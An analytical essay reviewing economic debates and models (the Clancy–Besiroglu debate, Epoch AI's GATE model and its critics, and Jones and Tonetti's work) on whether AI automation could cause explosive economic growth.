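Before automation, Y equaled L, so the second factor is the gain from automation. This factor is the formula from Erdil and Besiroglu's review, with 1−β in place of f. At β = 0.75, each remaining task gets four times as many people, which raises output fourfold even if tasks cannot substitute for one another. At ρ = −0.65, abundant output from the automated tasks also partly makes up for scarcity in the others. This multiplies output by another 8.4, for a total gain of about 34-fold.

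The debate contains no such calculation, but the formula makes it easy to try different assumptions. The growth rates here come from automation alone:

| Share of tasks automated | Substitution between tasks | Rise in output | Average growth if it takes 25 years | Average growth if it takes 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2-fold | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 50% | ρ = −0.65 | 5.8-fold | 7.3% | 1.8% |
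| 75% | None | 4-fold | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 75% | ρ = −0.65 | 34-fold | 15% | 3.6% |
| 90% | None | 10-fold | 9.6% | 2.3% |
| 90% | ρ = −0.65 | 350-fold | 26% | 6.0% |

Only one of these averages is above 20% a year, the rate that would count as explosive in the debate. But growth could vary within each period. If machines took over 75% of tasks in 25 years, at a constant 3% of the original tasks each year, growth in the last ten years would average 22% at ρ = −0.65, just above the threshold. If the same change took a century, growth in the last ten years would average 7%. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, growth in the last ten years would average only 8% even in the 25-year case.

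Who is right depends on how easily tasks substitute for one another (measured by ρ), how many tasks people keep, and how fast machines take over the rest. Neither Clancy nor Besiroglu gave a value for ρ. Besiroglu is right about 75% automation if ρ is around −0.65 and the change takes one generation, while Clancy is right if ρ is much lower or the change takes a century.

Besiroglu's figures imply different values of ρ. If output rises ten to 100 times while people keep a quarter of all tasks, ρ is between about −1.5 and −0.4. But if doubling output takes ten times as many digital workers, ρ is about −2, assuming that AI starts out matching the people it replaces. At −2, output rises only eightfold in total, or about 9% a year over 25 years. He called the tenfold figure conservative, so he may not have believed it, but if it is right, 75% automation would probably not be enough for explosive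 growth.

The table also favors Besiroglu's position by assuming unlimited machines. If machines did only ten times the work people had done on each automated task, 75% automation at ρ = −0.65 would raise output 7.5-fold instead of 34-fold. Even a thousand times the work would raise output only about 30-fold.

The two also applied the model to different tasks, Clancy to those that go into research and Besiroglu mostly to those that go into the whole economy. Because ideas get harder to find, a 34-fold rise in effective research effort would eventually raise total factor productivity (TFP) only about threefold, at the usual estimate of the return to research. Automating production would have a larger direct effect, but that effect would come later if AI masters science long before construction.

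### Whether AI would automate faster than earlier machines

Clancy thought history was evidence against even a temporary explosion. Cranes replaced dockworkers, robots replaced assembly line workers, and electronic computers replaced people who did calculations by hand. Firms could have built as many of these machines as they liked, and the displaced workers moved to other jobs, yet growth stayed steady. Besiroglu expected investors to concentrate on automating whatever was still holding back growth, because that would be most profitable. Clancy replied that this had always been true, and that growth had not picked up even though wages had risen and the country spent far more on research than a century earlier.

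Besiroglu said earlier machines each took over a small part of production and often required expensive changes elsewhere. Engineers also had to design each machine, and the supply of engineers grows slowly. A sufficiently general AI could take over many kinds of work at once, with fewer changes to how firms operate. Developers could also improve it by buying more computing power, which takes money more than ingenuity. He expected the world to have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of having enough for the first 20%.

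As evidence, Besiroglu said that the computing power used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade, a roughly 100-million-fold increase. These figures are inconsistent, because doubling at that rate for a decade gives about a million-fold increase. Clancy did not notice the error, and replied that a 100-million-fold increase had not yet sped up the economy. This is only weak evidence against Besiroglu, because AI still did very little of the economy's work in 2023, and neither model predicts an acceleration until it does more. But it does show that computing power can grow enormously without automating many tasks. Besiroglu's timetable depends on a link between computing power and automation that nobody had observed beyond the first few percent of tasks.

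Besiroglu had a better answer to the idea that AI might be a poor substitute for human work. He thought this would delay explosive growth but make the eventual jump bigger. The formula supports this. At ρ = −2, output rises eightfold as people's share of tasks falls from 100% to 25%, and another elevenfold as it falls from 25% to 5%. However, the later gain comes only if machines can do those tasks, which Clancy doubted.

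Clancy said that explosive growth would need automation to accelerate or become complete, and Besiroglu agreed that this was most likely true. Besiroglu expected both to happen. He saw no reason why people should always find a convenient gap in what AI could do, especially once it had a million times more computing power. Clancy had written in his explainer that the last few percent of research tasks would probably turn out to be harder and more important than expected, so that full automation would always seem close.

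### Clancy's many small bottlenecks

Clancy's best guess was that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow AI down. Robots might not be good enough for physical work. Many jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow, diseases take time to progress, and people have only so many hours a day for films and games. People still go to concerts even though they can listen to the best performances ever recorded. New drugs need clinical trials, new buildings need planning permission, and plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. In politics, advertising and patent disputes, extra intelligence on one side may mostly cancel out extra intelligence on the other.

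Clancy said that none of these problems would prevent explosive growth alone, but that together they might. He imagined people overcoming them steadily but more slowly than AI optimists expect. By the time people had overcome them, the activities that benefit least from extra intelligence might make up a large share of the economy.

Besiroglu replied to the items he found most compelling, starting with regulation. He argued, as he and Erdil later did in their review, that controls would become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling by about 60% a year, so hobbyists would be able to afford the largest training runs of 2023 within ten years. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost about $10,000 after ten years. He accepted that regulation had arguably slowed nuclear energy and gene drives (genetic changes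 designed to spread through a wild population). But in the later interview with Hear This Idea, he pointed out that energy earns only about 5% of the world's income, while labour earns 65% to 70%, so countries gave up much less by neglecting nuclear power than they would by neglecting AI.

This is a good reply to the idea of banning AI development, but most of Clancy's examples were rules about AI's use. A hospital cannot easily hide that it treats patients with an unapproved drug, even though a hobbyist may be able to hide a training run. Cheaper training also does not shorten clinical trials.

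Besiroglu also suggested that AI might weaken the democratic process that protects such rules. If human labour lost most of its value, and governments could automate the suppression of protests, the people who profited from AI might decide how to regulate it. He called this very unfortunate. Clancy objected that Besiroglu was assuming AI had already become very powerful. If slow data collection or some other bottleneck kept it weaker, it would not have these political effects. Besiroglu concluded that it was hard to be confident either way about regulation as a whole.

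Besiroglu addressed the time that experiments take by supposing that AI had increased the thinking devoted to research a thousandfold. Engineers could then launch tens or hundreds of different rockets at once, instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying again a year later. This would waste rockets, but a richer society could afford it. AI could also design more informative experiments, and simulations of cars, chips or drug toxicity could replace some tests.

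Rockets suit this argument because each test is short and most of the delay comes from redesigning and rebuilding. The argument works less well when the test itself is slow. If doctors need five years to learn whether a treatment prevents a disease, testing a hundred treatments at once gives them more options but doesn't get them an answer any sooner. Clancy called many of Besiroglu's suggestions speculative, which seems fair for his suggestions about experiments.

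Besiroglu was more convincing about raw materials. He said that anyone claiming a scarce material would hold back growth must show that the economy cannot do without it, that even much better technology could not replace it, and that producers could not increase the supply about tenfold. He did not know whether rare earth metals met these conditions, but Clancy had offered no evidence that they did. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Besiroglu later gave the example of silicon, which is extremely abundant. He and his host also agreed that manufacturers who cannot replace a material directly can often change the component or product that uses it.

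Aghion and colleagues describe two limits that Clancy could have emphasized more. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. If some essential activities are like power stations, even a superintelligent AI could not improve them much. Good ideas may also be running out. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI might be a better fisherman but would not put more fish in the pond.

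In the formula, many small bottlenecks have the same effect as one large one. Twenty-five obstacles that each protect 1% of tasks leave a quarter of all tasks to people, which is the share Besiroglu had set as his test. Besiroglu answered the obstacles one at a time, so he did not show that together they would protect less than that. But Clancy never estimated the total. Licences and planning rules are also more likely to delay automation than to prevent it, and Clancy did not say how long the delays would last. His list is good evidence that automation will take longer than the technology alone requires, but much weaker evidence that it will take a century.

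### Whether the models can be trusted

More fundamentally, Clancy doubted that any economic model could answer the question. Economists have to simplify a complicated economy to model it, and they try to choose simplifications that do not affect the result. But a simplification that is harmless when growth is 2% may distort the result when growth is 20%. He thought the models were good evidence that AI would speed up growth, but not good enough to predict by how much.

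He connected this to a doubt about how powerful intelligence is. AI with far more reasoning ability could probably transform the world if reasoning were powerful enough to forecast a completely transformed economy. But if reasoning is too weak for that, AI may also change the world more slowly than both optimists and pessimists expect.

Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that his main argument requires only AI that can replace people and whose numbers can be increased by spending more money. The AI need not be unusually intelligent, since ten million extra engineers would raise output even if none of them could predict next year's growth rate.

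Distrust of models also weakens Clancy's case, because the explanation of how automation can continue without speeding up growth comes from a model too. Without models, Clancy can still cite more than a century of 2% growth in the United States, and Besiroglu the much longer record of past accelerations. Someone who trusted neither the models nor either record should probably choose a wider range than 10% to 20%.

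In the later interview, Besiroglu gave some reasons to share Clancy's doubt. The usual production models cannot represent tasks that no person could do, such as reading a whole book in ten seconds, so they may underestimate AI. He also roughly calculated that the best-known estimate of the return to research for the whole economy rests on effectively three data points. His favourite argument for explosive growth uses that estimate, but it would still work with a much lower value if doubling all labour and capital doubles output.

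Besiroglu also complained in the interview that many economists refuse to consider AI that could replace most workers. Clancy accepted that premise for the sake of the debate, but several of his bottlenecks, such as poor robots and missing data, are reasons why AI might never become that capable. An economist who fully accepted the premise would have to rely on the rest of Clancy's list, mainly regulation, slow experiments and people's preference for dealing with other people.

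### Where the two ended

Besiroglu concluded that, if AI of this kind arrives, any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% would reasonably reflect the evidence. His opening figure of 65% is inside that range, so he had not clearly changed his mind, but he was claiming less precision. Clancy gave no new figure. He still thought most possible paths would not lead to explosive growth, and the top of his opening range was 20%, below Besiroglu's closing range.

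Clancy accepted that the loop between AI and ideas could happen in principle, and that some industries might progress explosively, though he expected their products to become cheap and the industries to shrink as a share of GDP. Besiroglu accepted that regulation might plausibly keep growth close to its historical rate. But Clancy was still not persuaded that more computing power would make automation much faster than before, nor was Besiroglu that any large group of tasks would stay out of AI's reach.

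Besiroglu later became more confident. He told Hear This Idea that the chance of explosive growth was about three-quarters if AI could replace most workers, then put the unconditional chance of very high growth this century at close to 80%. These were rough numbers given in conversation, and they are hard to reconcile if taken literally, because dropping the condition should normally lower the probability. He did not expect the change soon. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast listing, describes him and Erdil as having timelines of 2045 or later.

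The disagreement about bottlenecks has continued since the debate. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) still attributes the gap between the two camps largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously limit growth. Clancy had proposed that he and Besiroglu meet again once GDP per person has tripled, to see what each got right. That would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

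## Epoch's GATE model and the criticism from both sides

Clancy and Besiroglu each assumed a pace of automation, and much of their disagreement came from their different assumptions. Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and others at Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which calculates the pace from how much the world invests in AI. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates both investment and automation, which simpler models take as given.

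Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) wrote *GATE*, the paper that describes the model, for both economists and AI researchers. It was meant to give economists a simple account of how developers turn money into more capable AI, and to show AI researchers the constraints that economists care about, such as the cost of expanding an industry quickly and the tasks that hold back the rest. Epoch AI's post announcing the model, *GATE* (2025), came with a website where anyone can change the assumptions and rerun the model. Epoch hoped this would make the debate more transparent.

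### From investment to output and back

The loop begins with money for computing. Some of it buys chips, and some pays for research into better chips and better software. What counts is effective compute:

C = Q × S

Q is the number of calculations that the world's AI chips can do in a year, and S is the efficiency of the software, set to 1 in 2025. When S doubles, every existing chip does twice as much useful work. A better chip design helps only the chips that factories make afterwards. Software improves according to the research equation from growth theory, with money in place of researchers:

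growth rate of S = θ × I^λ / S^φ

I is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant fitted to current progress. Chip design follows an equation of the same form. The cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of adding them, and the world loses 30% of its chips each year to failure and obsolescence.

Part of the effective compute goes into training AI. The share of tasks that AI can do depends on accumulated training compute, with some allowance for letting a model work longer on hard problems. That share stays fixed until training compute passes a threshold, then rises by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase until AI can do every task. If automation started at 10^26 calculations and finished at 10^36, each tenfold increase would let AI do another tenth of the tasks it could not do at the start.

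The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". Their number on any task is the compute assigned to it, divided by the compute needed to match one person. They join human workers in the task equation of Aghion, Jones and Jones, and the result combines with ordinary capital:

T = (∫ (Lᵢ + Nᵢ)^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Lᵢ and Nᵢ are the human and digital workers on task i, and Nᵢ is zero if AI cannot yet do the task. T is the total amount of work, K is ordinary capital and Y is gross world product. A, the general level of technology, never changes. Users can add land or another resource in fixed supply, but the default settings leave it out.

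An imaginary planner then divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research. The planner knows the future and picks the whole path that gives people the most well-being over time:

maximise the sum over time of e^(−(β−n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η)

Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth. The discount rate β is 5% a year, so the planner cares somewhat less about later years. The default value of η is 1.45, so doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to about 37% of what it was. No formula solves this problem, so a program starts from a guess and keeps adjusting it. Epoch AI warns users that odd results may be errors in this search. A member of the team counts more than forty parameters and calls the method "clunky" in *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch AI post from about a year later.

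### The evidence for ρ

Erdil and colleagues set ρ, which governs how much scarce tasks hold back the rest, at −0.65. They based this on a 2019 review in which Michael Knoblach and co-authors examined studies of the American economy and put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity, ρ ranges from −1.22 to −0.15, nearly the same range that Erdil and Besiroglu had used in their review. GATE's value is meant to be the midpoint, though the exact midpoint is −0.69. Averaging the elasticities first and then converting to ρ would have given −0.52.

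A bigger problem is that GATE's value, like Erdil and Besiroglu's range, comes from studies of substitution between workers and machines, not between tasks. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that there is very little evidence on substitution between tasks. The website accepts any value from −5 to −0.2.

### Over 20% growth with 30% of tasks automated

When Epoch AI launched GATE, it reported that growth in the model was 6% to 60% a year during automation, or 2 to 20 times the usual 3%. Three months later Potlogea and Ho, two of the model's builders, wrote that on the default settings, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when AI can do roughly 50% to 70% of them. They had expected explosive growth from GATE, but not so early.

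The default run also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible".

The 30% figure is easy to misread, because the growth comes from the speed at which AI takes over further tasks. The equations show how fast that has to be, if digital workers are plentiful, displaced people move to other tasks, and capital grows in step with output:

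| Share of all tasks that AI takes over each year, starting from 30% | Growth at ρ = −0.65 | Growth at ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 20% | 9% |
| 10 percentage points | 44% | 19% |

If automation advances at Clancy's pace of about 1% a year, growth is ordinary even at the default ρ, but at ten points a year it is close to explosive even with very severe bottlenecks. This is probably why Potlogea and Ho found that stricter values of ρ usually did not prevent an acceleration and concluded that economists overrate the Baumol effect. But the table supports Clancy as much as it supports them. Automation is fast in GATE because the planner spends so much on it.

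In the default run, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of gross world product. Potlogea and Ho explain that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and that AI able to do all their work would take over much of that value, so bringing full automation forward by even a short time justifies enormous spending. They compare the $25 trillion with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for the Stargate data centres.

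The gap is wider than that comparison suggests, since Stargate's money was to be spread over several years. At the launch, Epoch described computing investment of 10% of world output as a 50-fold increase, which puts the actual level at about 0.2%, or $220 billion. The planner's figure is therefore around a hundred times too high. It would also use up most of the world's saving, which Erdil and colleagues put at 27% of output. (In March, Epoch had given the default figure as 20% of output, nearly $20 trillion, and already called it unrealistic.)

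### The three restraints

Because the default run was so extreme, the team added three optional features that might moderate it. Potlogea and Ho turned on all three together.

Companies may do too little AI research because others learn from it, which keeps the companies from capturing all of its benefits. The first restraint, an "R&D wedge," represents this by making research look less productive to the planner. When Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10, as if every $10 of research spending had the effect of $1, the model's AI investment in 2025 barely changed.

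That is less surprising than it sounds. The default λ is 0.14, so research spending already has strongly diminishing returns, and 10^−0.14 is 0.72. Making research look ten times less effective in dollars therefore cuts its apparent effect on progress by only 28%. The wedge also leaves spending on chips alone. (The printed formula for the marginal return seems to lack a division by the wedge. Taken literally, it would make research look more attractive.)

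The second restraint is investor uncertainty. Potlogea and Ho assumed the planner saw a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it would automate all of them. Together with the wedge, this reduced the model's AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%, still around 75 times the actual level.

But the uncertainty is only in the planner's beliefs. In this option, Erdil and colleagues assume that full automation is always possible, and the planner learns this once AI passes 30%. The option therefore excludes a world in which AI actually gets stuck at 30%.

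The third restraint stops people from changing jobs, so they stop working when AI takes over their tasks. By default, they move at once to tasks that still need people. If digital workers were unlimited and AI did 40% of tasks, total work could rise 3.7-fold if people could change jobs but only 2.2-fold if they couldn't. The authors acknowledge that both cases are extreme, since real workers retrain slowly and some never find similar work.

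With all three restraints applied, growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in twentieth-century East Asia. It became explosive around full automation. The restraints slow the loop considerably but could not have stopped it, because they all leave in place the assumption that more computing eventually automates every task.

### Golub on people, markets and new tasks

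The economist Ben Golub admired GATE in a review that Epoch AI published. He had not seen earlier work that separated better hardware, which improves only new chips, from better software, which improves all chips. He expected this part of the model to become a benchmark and thought a leading economics journal might publish the paper.

His main reservation was that ρ is constant. Golub pointed to work by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs on how the relation between people and AI may change as AI improves. An AI system that does routine work may at first make an experienced professional more valuable, then later supervise or replace them. A constant ρ cannot represent this change. Golub suspected that letting ρ vary over time or between parts of the economy might change many of the model's broad conclusions as well as its exact figures. He suggested this for later work and did not ask Epoch to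 build it into GATE.

Golub said his only real disagreement was about "accumulable labour". Erdil and colleagues write as if society accumulates digital workers the way it accumulates machines. Golub objected that people switch copies of an AI model on and off as needed, and that what accumulates is algorithms and specialised equipment. He is right about the economics, but the equations already work that way, since the number of digital workers is compute divided by the compute each worker requires. Renaming them would not change any results, but it might have made the paper easier for macroeconomists to accept, which was part of the paper's purpose.

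Golub accepted a planner as a starting point, because competing firms in sufficiently complete markets would make the same choices, except that they would ignore the benefits of their research to others. He wanted Epoch to add taxes and subsidies, because these could change investment greatly and governments will want to know their effects. Real companies might also overspend if they were racing for a monopoly. They also ignore the harm that AI could do to everyone else, for instance through biological hazards, so Golub doubted that more AI research is always better for society.

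He also asked what would happen if AI created new work for people, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. GATE has a fixed list of tasks, so AI eventually learns to do all of them. This matters for growth as well as jobs, because if new human tasks kept appearing, the share that AI could do might never reach 100%, and the economy could stay in something like Clancy's steady case. Erdil and colleagues mention that some commentators expect this, and leave it for a future version.

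### Greenblatt on AI that surpasses people

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, reviewed GATE from the takeoff side and found it far too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he praises its treatment of how AI revenue funds more chip factories, but he considers some of its assumptions fatal and "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". When he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, the result was far less aggressive than the future he thinks most likely. He spent about three hours on the review, skimmed some sections, and says he was unsure whether different settings would have met his objections.

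GATE's equations support Greenblatt's main point. In the model, a digital worker is worth a certain number of human workers, and AI that can do every human task cannot gain further abilities. It cannot invent a product that no person could have invented, or find a way to build a chip factory in a month. Greenblatt thinks very advanced AI might even bypass the present chip industry, perhaps through nanotechnology.

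GATE also doesn't model AI doing research. Progress in software depends on research spending, and with λ at 0.14, a tenfold increase in spending speeds it up by only 38%. To get 0.14, Erdil and colleagues started with 0.4, an estimate for extra human effort from the study of the chess program Stockfish. They multiplied it by 0.35 because research labour grows less than proportionally with the budget. This adjustment makes sense while researchers are people, who are scarce. Once AI can do the research, a larger budget buys more of it by paying for more compute, but GATE still applies the 0.35.

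The 0.35 lowers the return to software research (λ/φ) from 1.25 (0.4/0.32) to 0.44. A return of 1.25 would be high enough for better software to keep speeding up its own improvement. Users can raise λ, but the money for research still has to come out of world output. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE therefore cannot represent what takeoff modelers call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself rapidly before the wider economy has changed much. Several orders of magnitude of software progress in one year would require the model's economy to grow by more than 1,000% that year.

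### Fradkin and Benzell on the early years

Andrey Fradkin of Boston University and Seth Benzell of Chapman University, two economists who study technology, discussed the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), an episode of their podcast that came out soon after the model's release. Both initially put the chance of 20% world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Reading the paper hardly changed Fradkin's view and made Benzell slightly more doubtful.

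Benzell didn't rule out an intelligence explosion within a few years, but he doubted that it could show up in GDP so soon. He estimated that about a quarter of work is remote, and that AI could take over roughly that share without robots or other new equipment. Even then, he argued, firms would have to automate all of it by 2027 to get near 20% growth. He was using Acemoglu's method, which would give a one-off gain of about 14% from automating a quarter of all tasks. GATE's equations give about 61%, even with no new capital, if digital workers are unlimited and everyone they displace finds other work at once. His arithmetic is therefore less decisive than he thought. His stronger objection is to the idea that firms everywhere could reorganise in two years.

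The two made Golub's complaint about ρ more concrete. GATE requires a single number for how well any task substitutes for any other, and Benzell had no idea how anyone would estimate it for trimming a hedge and driving a bus. He thought most pairs of tasks probably substitute for each other quite well. But the few that do not can limit the total amount of work done, and an average hides them. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks without limit. With ρ at −0.65, the amount of work can rise about 350-fold, but if the last tenth is much harder to do without, and ρ between it and the rest is −3, the limit is about 22-fold. For this reason, Benzell advised users of the website to choose a low ρ.

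Benzell and Fradkin also criticized the link between compute and automation. The default requirement for full automation is 10^36 calculations, compared with about 10^25 for training GPT-4, and the website lets users raise it to 10^41. Benzell chose the most pessimistic value available and still got world growth of 10% a year within a decade. He thought a useful model should at least allow for no takeoff at all. Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens, and the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found this suspicious because nobody knows the right value. A one-year delay is small, however, and Benzell's inability to avoid a takeoff is the more serious finding because it means the range of settings excludes what many economists expect.

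Benzell also complained that he could see no reason for 10% of tasks to start out automated. A footnote in the second version of the paper explains that the team chose this share so that the model's initial spending on computing would match actual spending. But as soon as the planner starts investing, the model's spending differs from actual spending by a factor of a hundred.

Benzell objected most to GATE's planner, because governments disagree about where production should happen, competing labs duplicate one another's training runs, and people who earn from capital may save more or less than those who earn wages. About a year earlier, he had advised Besiroglu over lunch to let users set the saving rate. The $25 trillion would then have been an assumption anyone could change, whereas GATE derives it from a formula for well-being that few users will know how to adjust.

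Correcting for some of their criticisms would raise GATE's growth projections. The model leaves out ways AI could improve general technology, such as running a factory's heating more efficiently, but Benzell thought AI would be especially useful for work that machines already do. Fradkin guessed that the world invests too little in AI because inventors capture so little of the benefit. He valued GATE mainly for setting out what technologists believe in terms that economists can argue with. Benzell agreed, but didn't think it was ready to be used for planning.

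### What Epoch changed

The reviews seem to have changed the paper more than the model. In the paper's second version, Epoch reworded a sentence about large models and complex tasks that Golub had quoted. That version also has a footnote calling labour accumulation a metaphor, and Epoch cites Ide and Talamàs where it admits that one constant ρ is too simple. Golub had raised both points, so he probably prompted these passages. He had also asked for the main text to explain how the program solves the model, but that explanation is still in an appendix.

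The model kept its constant ρ, its planner and its fixed list of tasks. According to its documentation, it also still holds general technology constant, which Epoch AI promises to improve on in future versions. Erdil and colleagues give a practical reason for this. If AI could improve technology everywhere, output would often approach infinity, and the program could no longer compare paths.

According to Potlogea and Ho, the team added the three restraints during development because its own results looked implausible, not in response to the reviewers. The restraints don't do what the reviewers asked for. The R&D wedge covers one of the market failures on Golub's list but none of the taxes and subsidies, and stopping people from changing jobs doesn't let their relation to AI evolve. Epoch also describes the wedge inconsistently. In the paper, the planner underestimates research that is actually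 as productive as before, but Epoch concedes in the documentation that the wedge lowers the true benefits too, and calls this conservative.

Epoch AI became more explicit about what GATE is for. It tells users that the results are not its own forecasts, that they hold only if the assumptions do, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

### Is confident scepticism hard to justify?

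In June 2025 Potlogea and Ho advised optimism about AI and growth, held with moderate confidence, and criticised people who were sure either way. They were most critical of the confident sceptics, whom they believed to be dominant among economists and whose position they found "very difficult to rationalize". In a footnote they give an example of extreme scepticism, which is believing there is less than a 1% chance that growth will exceed 30% a year by the end of the century.

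Their main evidence is that growth sped up in most of their simulations, even after they added obstacles that sceptics raise. But in every run, enough computing lets AI do all tasks, including physical ones, with no robots to build. Varying the other settings therefore doesn't address sceptics who reject that premise. Potlogea and Ho worried that adding more bottlenecks would force the model towards a desired answer, but leaving out every bottleneck that could produce a different answer raises the same worry.

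They also took comfort from being criticized from both sides, but the two sets of critics object to different parts of the model. Fradkin and Benzell dispute its projections for the first few years, while Greenblatt disputes what it projects as AI passes human ability. Errors in different periods don't cancel out, so GATE could be too fast in 2027 and too slow later.

GATE also predicted far more investment in AI than has happened. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes, may be too attached to the status quo, or may see real obstacles that GATE leaves out, such as the cost of robots. They admit that they cannot tell which explanation matters most, but they still count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could just as well be evidence against the model. If investors are holding back because they expect full automation later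 than GATE projects, then the growth forecasts are wrong for the same reason as the investment forecast. Actual spending has risen quickly since 2025 but is still a small fraction of the model's $25 trillion.

The investment figures mainly undermine GATE's new finding, that growth would surge long before full automation. That finding depends on AI taking over tasks very quickly, which in turn depends on the planner's spending. Lower investment would also delay full automation, but growth could still become explosive once it arrived. GATE adds little independent support for that second conclusion, which was already in Erdil and Besiroglu's review, rests on the same mechanism, and comes from some of the same people.

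Potlogea and Ho are still right to reject the extreme position, for reasons that don't depend on GATE. To hold it, someone who gives AI a 20% chance of being able to do nearly all work early enough this century would have to put the chance of explosive growth below 5% even if such AI arrived. That is hard to defend when the size of the bottlenecks is so uncertain. But few of the economists in this debate have claimed anything so strong. Fradkin and Benzell's one-in-a-thousand estimate was for a single year. Clancy gave explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance assuming the AI arrives, and GATE gives him little reason to raise that estimate.

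## Newer models of bottlenecks and of AI doing research

In GATE, growth surged because the planner bought automation so quickly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti instead measured the speed of automation from American history and projected it forward. In a January draft, they calculated that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 than if growth had never sped up, and 19% higher by 2060. In a March draft, they changed several settings, dropped the 4% figure from their summary, and added a scenario in which growth explodes before 2060. They mark both drafts as preliminary.

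### Seventy years of automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hand a task to machines once machines become cheaper than people. To find out how often this had happened, they considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed tasks that businesses did in 1950 and still do, then estimated the share of each task that machines did in each decade.

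By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, at a fairly steady pace. This gives some support to Clancy's account, which had assumed a steady pace.

Jones and Tonetti then combined the estimates with official figures for output, wages and capital. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Most growth came from moving work from people to machines that kept getting better. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken on no new tasks, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened.

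This result depends heavily on the speed of automation that ChatGPT reported. If machines took over tasks at half that speed, the minimum gap would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. In January the authors called the ChatGPT estimates the "weak link" in their results. Their printed instructions for the car industry include a question about the fraction of farms that had automated each task, evidently left over from the work on agriculture.

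The two also assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with ρ at −1 in January and about −2.3 in March. Like Epoch, they rely on studies of how easily machines replace workers, but they argue that such studies give only an upper bound on ρ. When machines get cheaper, firms hand them more tasks, so machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks are. If so, GATE's −0.65 is possible only at the top of the range of estimates they cite. They also point to computers, whose share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

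The effect of AI on GDP depends heavily on ρ. Suppose AI did all cognitive work in unlimited quantity, and that this work makes up half of wages, or a third of GDP. GDP would then rise by about 19% with ρ at −2.3, by 50% at −1, and by 87% at GATE's −0.65. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's overview, gives 19% as the effect of replacing half of all economic inputs, but in this formula, with ρ at −2.3, 19% is the effect of replacing a third.

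The calculation assumes that the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks, doubling the labour on each, GDP would rise by about 48% even at the lower ρ.

### Why the explosion comes so late

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add a loop. A fixed share of output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks and raise output again. AI has no separate place in this loop. It is simply the next stage of automation. The strength of the loop is

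Φ = (λ/φ) × (a + m × s/(1 − s))

Here λ/φ is the return to research, which they set at a third. When the stock of ideas grows by 1%, people get a% better at their tasks and machines get m% better at theirs. Capital's share of income, s, is the weight of the machines' tasks in production, and dividing by 1 − s allows for the extra output that firms reinvest. In the March scenario that continues past trends, a is 0.5, m is 4.13 and s is 0.36, so Φ is 0.95. (The printed settings seem to swap two parameters. Taken literally, they would make s 0.41 and Φ 1.13.)

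If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating even if the population stays constant. If it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, which in this case is 19% a year, though the economy would take centuries to get near it. The January settings gave a Φ of 1.40. Within ten weeks, the central case went from an eventual explosion to none, yet the projected gain for 2060 only fell from 19% to 13%. Whether Φ is just above or just below 1 is almost no guide to growth in the next few decades.

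Even when the conditions for explosive growth are met, the explosion can take a very long time. In a simplified version of the model, income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1) × g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With the January values of Φ = 1.40 and g = 1.4%, that is about 178 years. The process is slow because the feedback loop depends on extra output, and an economy growing at 1.4% a year takes half a century to double.

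Jones and Tonetti also compared three assumptions about how far automation eventually goes. In their central case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the second, 3% of tasks always need a person, and in the third, machines eventually do everything. At the historical speed of automation, all three paths look the same for 75 years. Clancy and Besiroglu had debated at length whether people would keep some last group of tasks, but in this model the answer hardly affects growth before 2100.

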